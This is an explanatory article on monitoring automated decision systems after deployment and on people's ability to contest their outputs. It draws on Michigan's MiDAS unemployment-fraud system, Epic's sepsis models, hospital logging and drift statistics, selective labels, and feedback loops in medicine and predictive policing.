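# Post-deployment monitoring of automated outputs and the right to contest them

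## What does it mean to monitor an automated output, and to contest one?

Banks, public agencies, hospitals and websites use automated systems to score people, flag them, rank them and write about them. Some of these outputs are wrong, and often nobody can tell at the time. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system after an organisation has put it into real use, partly to find such errors. Contestation means that a person argues that an output or a decision is wrong and asks for it to be corrected. Michigan's unemployment office ran a system from 2013 to 2015 in which both safeguards failed for almost two years, and most of the basic terms are easiest to define using that case.

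### The Michigan fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to run its benefits system and detect benefits fraud. Judge Alice Batchelder described the process in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A case opened when a former employer objected to a claim, or when the software found a mismatch between a person's benefits and their wages. The software spread a quarter's wages evenly over its thirteen weeks, so someone who drew benefits in January and then earned $1,300 in a new job in March appeared to have earned $100 every week, including the weeks on benefits.

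The software then sent a questionnaire, which did not contain the word "fraud". Its first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and the software ignored the answer "No". The second was why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. "I needed the money" led to an automatic finding of fraud, as did the two answers indicating that someone else had filed or certified the claim. Four others led to a finding of overpayment by mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. The software also treated failure to reply within ten days as fraud, and federal Department of Labor investigators concluded that most of the fraud findings resulted from such failures.

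The silence is easy to explain. The software searched six years back, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped drawing benefits, and it used whatever postal or email address it had on record. Thousands of letters came back undelivered. The later letters, which announced the finding, gave a telephone number, but the state's Auditor General found that more than 90 percent of calls to it went unanswered. The penalty was four times the benefits, plus interest at 1 percent a month. Batchelder calculated that $400 in benefits became a debt of $3,232 after four years. If people did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds or part of their wages. The court's majority gave a milder account of how the agency treated the four remaining plaintiffs. It said the agency had sent each of them notices with thirty days to protest and several levels of appeal, and had taken money only months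 or years later.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS is out of date. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that there were 53,633 fraud flags and that the state had found 93 percent of those reviewed so far to be wrong. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) put the number reviewed at 22,427. After Congressman Sander Levin pressed for more, the state reviewed the rest. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment office, gives the results for 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the software had decided without an investigator, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the software had opened and then passed to one. Including the appealed cases, the accusations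 concerned 49,910 people.

These numbers call for caution because the state was reviewing its own work and because "wrong" has a narrow meaning here. In most of the reversed cases, the software was right that the person had received money they were not entitled to but wrong that they had meant to cheat, and the fourfold penalty depended on intent.

The agency, not the courts, stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the director gave the order because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Batchelder pointed to other pressures, including a lawsuit filed that April and a warning from the Department of Labor that automatic fraud findings were illegal, though the agency denied that the warning was the reason.

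A later federal settlement, announced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), put in writing reforms that were mostly in place already. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) established that people could sue the state for damages when it took their property without fair procedure. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records that a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. It covered only people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard. Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) put their number at more than 3,000, after a legal fight of more than eight years. The two supervisors in the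 federal case paid nothing because the Sixth Circuit majority gave them immunity, on the ground that no earlier case had clearly made such procedures unlawful.

### Two ways an error comes to light

The operator can check an automated output, or the person it affects can object to it. In Michigan, people inside the agency did raise concerns. The lawyer who headed its policy unit testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The project's head testified that the two of them had looked into an alleged tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and found none. The agency also had little financial reason to look harder. According to Michigan Public, its fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

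Grant Bauserman's case shows the second route. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. It declared its findings void and returned the money that September, after reviewing what he had sent. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, missed his deadline because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his refunds, rejected his appeal as late, and then reversed itself.

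People who object can give the operator facts about their own lives that are in no database. The Talent Investment Agency noted that hearings often turned up facts it had never seen. But people can object only if they know there is something to object to. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 percent of the total. The remaining errors stood until the agency reopened the files.

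The two routes can also inform each other. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the Auditor General's finding that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that came before them. That figure is a measurement of the system, though not a clean error rate, since the other 92 percent included cases that judges dismissed or sent back, and people who appeal are not typical of those who do not. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the shut-off. An operator who treated appeals as data as well as a workload would have had good reason to reopen the cases that nobody had appealed.

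### Outputs, decisions and outcomes

An *output* is the score, flag, ranking, recommendation or statement that a system produces. A *decision* is what an organisation then does about a person, such as refusing a loan or demanding money back. An *outcome* is what happens afterwards, such as a borrower repaying or a patient recovering. Judging whether an output was right requires a *label*, the recorded correct answer. A granted loan eventually provides a label, because the borrower either repays or does not. Fraud findings don't produce labels this way, because a false accusation that nobody answers leaves the same record as a true one, a closed case and a collected debt. Michigan got its labels only by having staff investigate the cases again.

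The *provider* develops the system and supplies it, the *deployer* uses it in its own work, and the *affected person* is whoever the output concerns, whether or not they use the system. These roles can overlap. Two private contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, helped to build MiDAS, but the agency's staff drafted the questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the claims against the contractors continue because it saw enough evidence that they had helped to cause the harm.

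Systems also differ in how much human involvement there is between the output and the person it affects. In some, the output is itself the decision, as it was in the 40,195 cases that MiDAS closed without a human. Others advise a person, who decides. The 22,589 cases that went on to an investigator were closer to this second kind. The state reversed them about half as often as the fully automated cases, which suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups may have differed to begin with. Investigators had still let stand thousands of accusations that the state later withdrew.

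Other systems produce information, such as summaries, answers to questions and encyclopedia articles, and may not make any decisions. If a chatbot falsely tells a stranger that an accountant was convicted of theft, the accountant has not been refused anything and receives no notice. She can still lose clients, and she may never learn why. Monitoring and contesting are both harder in such cases, because the provider has no file on her to reopen and she has no letter to answer.

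### Why tests before release are not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) adopts an equally broad definition for the US standards institute NIST. Monitoring includes counting errors, surveying users, auditing old cases and reading complaints.

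A test before release checks whether a system does what its builders expect. MiDAS would probably have passed. Its director testified that, despite some hiccups, "it did what we thought it was to do", and in a sense she was right. The software sent the letter, waited ten days and recorded fraud. The mistake was assuming that a person who doesn't answer has committed fraud. Some people don't answer because they have moved or no longer check an old account, and the builders could find out who they were only after the system began sending letters.

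Conditions also change after a system is tested. Employers start reporting wages differently, or a recession brings in claimants unlike those of the year before. Such *drift* can make a system less accurate even if nobody has changed its code. Systems that generate text are also harder to test because the same question can produce different answers on different days, and no test set covers everything users will ask.

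Early tests are still necessary, because monitoring finds an error after someone has suffered from it. A trial of the Michigan questionnaire on a few dozen honest claimants might well have exposed its faults before the first real letter went out.

### Contestation and its neighbours

People and organisations use "contest", "appeal" and "complain" loosely. A refused loan applicant, for example, might want any of five different things. Suppose she applies to a bank that lends only when its model puts the chance of repayment above 70 percent. The model puts hers at 62 percent, so the bank refuses. Her file contains an unpaid debt of $8,000.

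She can ask why. If the bank replies that the debt weighed most heavily, she has an *explanation*, but the refusal stands. If she accepts that the refusal was correct, she can pay off the debt and apply again next year, which is called *recourse*. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which takes the first decision as valid and changes the applicant, from contestation, which starts from the possibility that the decision was a mistake. The paper notes that researchers have given recourse far more attention.

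Now suppose that the debt belongs to another woman with the same name. Asking the bank to correct its records is *rectification*. It concerns the data, so the bank could delete the debt without reconsidering the refusal. To get the loan, she has to *contest* the refusal by arguing that she would repay and asking the bank to decide again. The false debt is then one of her grounds, but she could contest the refusal even if every entry in the file were accurate. She might still be a good risk because she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the model could not take into account.

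A *complaint* is broader and may not concern the decision. The loan applicant might object that the bank took six weeks to reply, or that it uses a model in lending decisions at all. The bank can apologise for the delay and still refuse her the loan.

The differences matter because an organisation can respond to one of these requests with the answer to another, and the person may not notice until a deadline has passed. Michigan's questionnaire had this defect. The plaintiffs in the Sixth Circuit case pointed out that none of its answers allowed a claimant to say she had met the conditions for receiving the money. The specific answers were all excuses, and the manager of the MiDAS project testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and probably fraud, before it sent the letter. The form had a small blank space for a statement below the list, but the software disregarded whatever the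 claimant wrote there unless she had chosen "Other".

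## How can an operator find out whether past outputs were right?

An operator can check past outputs by recording each one, waiting for its label and comparing the two. If outputs and labels differ too often, staff have to work out why, repair the system and reopen the cases it got wrong. Michigan's agency did most of this years late, by having staff review old files. Banks and hospitals try to do it routinely, but have trouble mainly because good labels are slow to arrive and expensive to produce.

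### Logging and linkage

A log entry needs at least the input, the model's version, the output and what a human did next. Without the input, nobody can later work out why a patient got a low score. If the version is missing, staff at a hospital that replaced its model in March will confuse the old model's errors with the new one's. The log needs the human action because a doctor who overrules bad advice may prevent the harm, and anyone who looked only at the patient's recovery would think the advice had been good.

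*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposed MedLog, a standard format for such entries, and a 2026 revision of the paper reports on four deployments. Each entry has nine fields: a header with the time and a unique identifier, the model, who or what ran it, the patient the output concerned, the input, the model's intermediate working, the output, the outcome, and any feedback from users.

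The identifier makes it possible to add facts to an entry later. The software opens the entry, with an empty outcome field, as soon as the model starts to run, so even a run that crashes is recorded. When a blood result or a diagnosis arrives hours or weeks later, another program sends it to the log with the same identifier, and the log adds it to the right entry.

Finding the right outcome is often harder than storing it. The diagnosis may be in another department's database, and it may be unclear whether a doctor gave a drug because of the model's advice. MedLog therefore lets a hospital record how strong the link is between each output and outcome. A doctor's statement that she acted on the advice is better evidence than her having acted an hour after it appeared.

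Michigan's agency already had the data to see which of the claimants who "failed to respond" had never received the questionnaire, and could have done so by matching its returned letters to its fraud findings.

An operator can start logging outputs before the system affects anyone. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that first runs each new model in "silent mode", where it scores real patients but clinicians do not see the scores. The hospital can then compare the scores with diagnoses that the model could not have influenced.

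Logs also have drawbacks. One MedLog deployment, in New York, produced 2.9 million entries in eight months, and such entries can contain health data. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep full records after a major update and only a sample in quieter periods. At the workshops Rao and colleagues held for NIST, one participant asked how to review system logs without invading people's privacy.

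### Labels that arrive late, or never

In lending, an operator waits about a year to find out whether predictions were right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose scorecard assigns 100 new customers an average default risk of 5 percent over the next twelve months. Default usually means three missed payments in that time. The bank lends using the scorecard for a year before it can compare the number of defaults with the expected five, a check that banking guidance calls *outcomes analysis*. Even then, 100 customers are weak evidence, because most groups of that size would have anywhere from two to nine defaults if the scorecard were perfectly accurate.

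Some labels never arrive. For example, if a bank refuses an applicant, it can't find out whether they would have repaid the loan. In medicine, getting a label may require paying a specialist to read the scan again, so hospitals look for a substitute. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing the system's results with the radiologist's final report. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a project that automates this comparison by having a language model extract diagnoses from the reports. The review warns that the substitute may be faulty. If the language model reads "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia, the hospital will count the imaging system's correct result as a mistake.

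Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that outputs can also change the outcomes that later serve as labels. For example, a warning may lead doctors to treat a patient, which prevents the predicted collapse.

### What to measure in the meantime

While banks wait for defaults, they watch who is applying. A scorecard that a bank fitted to one population may not work on another, so a change in the applicants is an early warning. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, the most widely used measure is the *population stability index*. The bank divides applicants into groups, for example by income, and compares each group's share now with its share when the bank built the model:

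index = sum over all groups of (share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so any group whose share has changed adds a positive amount, and the index is zero only if no share has changed. Suppose the shares of low, middle and high earners move from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 40, 30 and 30 percent.

| Income group | Before | Now | Now − before | ln(now ÷ before) | Product |
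|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Index | | | | | 0.063 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The index is still well below 0.1 even though the share of high earners has grown by half.

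The rule also uses the same threshold however many applicants the bank has counted. With 50 applicants, chance alone would produce a shift this large about one time in five. With 10,000, which a typical South African bank can easily score in a month, it would almost never do so. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, can flag trivial shifts when the sample is large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, and a standard test classifies the population as unstable, although no lender would care.

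Some changes in the inputs are harmless. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file, every customer gains one more credit enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody has become less likely to repay. The index still rises, and the bank has to investigate to find out that nothing is wrong.

The model can also fail badly while the index stays at zero. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans, including 500 to borrowers in its safest group, where it expects 2 percent to default, and 200 to borrowers in its riskiest, where it expects 10 percent. The borrowers have the same mix of incomes and debts as the people on whom the bank built the model, so the index is zero. A few months later the town's largest employer closes. Most of the safest group worked there, and 100 of them default instead of the expected 10, which makes the safest group twice as likely to default as the riskiest.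 The index is still zero because nothing on the application forms has changed. The bank can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes only once it has labels.

For this reason Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that operators should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of accuracy. Operators who measure accuracy still need to monitor the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays as a natural test and found that performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed. Detecting the change with drift detectors depended heavily on the number of images.

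Banks can calculate the same index for the scores themselves, which shows whether the model has started to rate more people as risky. However, a summary of the scores can be misleading, because the average may not move if one change in the applicants pushes scores up and another pushes them down.

Another early measure is how often people overrule or ignore the system. In one MedLog deployment, at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used data from wearable sensors to warn that a patient's tetanus was getting worse, and the log recorded whether clinicians responded. They were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware of the danger. For one patient, five alerts that clinicians had dismissed or doubted came within six hours of the patient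 progressing to the most severe stage, while another 20 were false alarms. A high override rate is therefore a reason to review the cases, but it doesn't establish whether the outputs were right.

Sampled expert review provides actual labels without the wait. The operator asks experts to judge a random sample of cases, preferably before they see what the system concluded. The sample has to be random because reviewing only disputed cases would miss the errors that nobody disputed, which were most of the errors in Michigan.

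### How many outputs to check

Expert time is expensive, so the operator needs to know how large the sample must be. Suppose a system has long had an error rate of 2 percent, and the operator wants to notice if it rises to 3 percent. By convention, she accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting both rises and falls, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula gives:

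n = [1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,750

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. An operator can check the result by comparing error counts. Among 1,750 outputs, an error rate of 2 percent produces 35 errors on average, and the count will rarely exceed 46 by chance. An error rate of 3 percent produces about 52 errors on average, and the count exceeds 46 about four times in five. If the 2 percent is only an estimate from an earlier sample, the operator needs about 3,800 outputs from each period.

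Checking enough outputs takes much longer for small groups of people. An operator who checks 100 outputs a week reaches 1,750 in about four months. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the cases, only about five of those weekly checks cover it, and reaching 1,750 takes almost seven years. If she settles for 100 cases from that minority, the error rate must rise to about 8 percent, four times its normal level, for her to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. She can sample small groups more heavily, which requires extra reviews. Otherwise she will detect only large failures there, and she can infer little about those groups from a low overall error rate.

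Weekly tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, produce two or three false alarms a year, and each week's sample is too small to reveal a modest rise in errors. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, deals with this by carrying evidence over from week to week. Each week the operator counts the errors, subtracts a reference value halfway between the acceptable and unacceptable numbers of errors, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero. If it rises above a threshold she set in advance, she investigates.

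With 100 checked outputs a week, the acceptable number of errors might be 2, the unacceptable number 3, the reference value 2.5 and the alarm line 5. Weekly counts of 2, 4, 3, 3, 4, 2, 4 and 3 errors then give running totals of 0, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 4, 3.5, 5 and 5.5, so the total passes the alarm line in the eighth week. No single week looked unusual, since a system with a true error rate of 2 percent produces four or more errors in about one week out of seven. A lower alarm line would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

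*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several projects that apply such charts to clinical AI. In another MedLog deployment, the University Hospital of Bern used one to track the gap in accuracy between men and women for BEACON, an intensive-care model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. In early February 2026 the chart briefly reached 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably reflected the small number of patients in each 18-day window; the whole pilot included only 64 women.

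### The Epic Sepsis Model

The history of a hospital sepsis model shows the value of checking a deployed system against independent labels. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

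In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The main measure was the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

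At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent). Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors were already giving antibiotics in time in many of the sepsis cases it flagged. The model flagged only 183 patients, 7 percent of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not treated promptly.

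Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the labels. The University of Michigan's account of the study, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such labels by picking up signs that doctors are already worried, which helps them little. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined onset differently. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

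Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and takes its labels from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had switched to the new one and kept the old one running silently. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

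Most of its alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. At the University of Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases developed in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model could not reliably warn of them. The labels also missed sepsis that doctors never treated, because the definition counted only patients who received cultures and antibiotics.

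Two other studies found that the model's apparent quality depends on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences. The Boston hospitals ran an untuned version of the model, so a hospital that tuned it would probably see better results. In the study by Wong and colleagues, which used tuned versions, a similar method gave AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85.

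The Boston study also shows that error rates are hard to estimate for small groups. It included 7,647 stays by patients under 34, but only 54 involved sepsis. The model caught 35 percent of those cases, compared with 62 percent across all ages. With so few cases, the true figure for patients under 34 could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) varied the label instead. Three established definitions gave 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases of sepsis among the same 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUC was 0.89 on the definition Epic had used for training, but dropped to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often the first sign that someone suspects sepsis.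 A weekly check over almost six months found no drift.

Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### From a discrepancy to a repair

A detailed log makes it much easier to find out why outputs and labels disagree. In Bern, doctors complained that BEACON raised too many alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care. The log, which had 223,840 entries on 212 patients, confirmed that 16.5 percent of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, and doctors were already at the bedside. The hospital stopped sending alarms during that hour.

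The same log revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. The longer a patient went without a blood test, the lower the model's risk estimate, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Those patients' average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors test patients they are worried about, and the model had apparently learned to associate a lack of tests with low risk. A nurse might have been reassured by a falling score when the data were just out of date. The developers had checked for this effect before release and found it minor, but their test left out times when lactate or blood-pressure readings were missing, which is when the fault appears.

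A model that predicts missed appointments is easier to check, because the operator finds out on the day whether the patient came. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York used one made by Epic, and Noori and colleagues compared 2,914,264 of its predictions with what happened. The AUC was a modest 0.646, and it fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. The model predicted that 31.7 percent of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5 percent did. Evening appointments were only 0.07 percent of the total, too few for the error to show up in an overall average. Women's health accounted for 42 percent of evening visits and 6 percent of the others, so the model had probably been trained on a different group of patients.

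Retraining on recent data is the usual fix for drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* simulated the use of a model from 2018 to 2023 to predict which emergency patients would need a bed. Without retraining, the model's AUC was 0.875 in those years, slightly higher than the 0.860 in its training data. Yet its average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.4. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed this problem, though its bed planners would have noticed it every day. Retraining every six months raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain.

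Drift can also affect quality measures that rely on a model's scores. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admissions and deaths. Between 2016 and 2021, the model became less accurate on several metrics, with the sharpest changes during the pandemic. As admissions and deaths became rarer, more of the patients it flagged turned out not to be at high risk. The agency also used the scores to choose which patients to count when measuring the quality of its palliative care, so that measure shifted too.

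Updating the model does not help people already affected by the old version's errors. To find them, staff can also search the log for every earlier case with the same fault, such as each low risk score in Bern that was based on day-old blood results.

It is uncertain how many operators go through all these steps. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) surveyed US hospitals for *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Of those that used predictive models in 2024, 79 percent said they evaluated or monitored them after introduction, but only 58 percent did so for all or most of their models, and 18 percent did not know. On the supplier side, Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9 percent of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration come with a plan for surveillance after release. These figures do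 not show what happens when monitoring finds a fault. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was often unclear what the plan was at that point.

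## Why can outcome records mislead once people act on the outputs?

A hospital or bank can log every output, link each one to what happened next, and still draw the wrong conclusion about its system. Staff act on the outputs, and their actions affect which outcomes the institution sees and sometimes change the outcomes themselves. A bank can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a patient treated after an alarm may avoid the collapse it predicted.

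### Outcomes that nobody sees

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines records in which a case has a label only if an earlier decision allowed the outcome to happen. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them, and judges try to release the people they trust.

The missing part of the record can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans, and borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of those, or 16 percent. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have defaulted. The default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2 percent, if none of them had, to 89 percent, if all of them had. The refused applicants were probably riskier than the accepted ones, but the only evidence of how much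 riskier is the lender's own judgement, which is what the operator wants to check.

Medical researchers have long called this problem *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors order definitive tests partly based on a patient's characteristics and their own suspicions. Suppose a model rates a woman with unusual symptoms as low risk, so nobody tests her heart, and she goes home with an undetected heart attack. An operator who assumes she was healthy because she has no diagnosis will count the model's mistake as a success.

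Retraining a model only on cases with recorded outcomes can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only people with a certain trait, and all of them turn out well. Each retraining then pushes the weight on that trait to the highest value allowed, because the data no longer include the rejected people, whose outcomes might have contradicted that weighting.

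### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Treatment can distort the records even when every case has a label. Suppose 100 patients on a ward will deteriorate unless somebody treats them. An alarm flags 80 of them, along with 20 patients who would have been fine. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment keeps 60 of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
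| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 80 of 100 = 80% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 = 80% | 20 of 40 = 50% |

*Precision* is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, and *sensitivity* is the share of deteriorating patients the alarm flagged. Both look much worse in the records than they are, because the 60 patients the treatment saved look like false alarms.

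The distortion grows as the treatment improves. Recorded precision and sensitivity would both be zero if the treatment had saved all 80 patients, and would both be the true 80 percent if it had saved nobody. A hospital that chose between alarms by their recorded accuracy would therefore favour one that led to useless treatment.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call such cases "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might withdraw a model because it works. They suggest that this effect may partly explain the poor results for Epic's sepsis model in 2021, though that depends on how much doctors had acted on the scores. Running a model in silent mode, where clinicians don't see its outputs, avoids the distortion.

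### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the bank's records seem to confirm the forecast.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit more.

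In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without it. After the hospital adopts the model, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the AUC, the measure of accuracy in the sepsis studies, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

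AUC can also rise because patients benefit. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the treatment helped the patients with good prospects, those patients would live longer and the gap in survival between them and the other patients would widen. An operator therefore can't interpret the change in AUC without knowing how doctors treated patients before the hospital used the model.

*Calibration*, another common measure, has a similar problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved their decisions. Either the doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care has changed. An operator might be pleased to see perfectly stable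 calibration, but it would mean that the model was useless for choosing treatment.

These proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, where patients differ in one yes-or-no trait and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of the same setting, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a pessimistic prediction could become permanent. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 percent. The model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold, so none of them gets ECMO. If the machines improve enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will not show it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*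 points out that a prediction can hinder learning even when it does not change the outcome. If doctors stop treating a patient who then dies, nobody can tell from the death whether the patient would have died anyway.

### The policing loop

An early bias can grow when an operator retrains a system on records the system helped create. The best-known example is PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur so police can patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran its published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use independently by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics.

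Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those neighbourhoods. Black residents would have faced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

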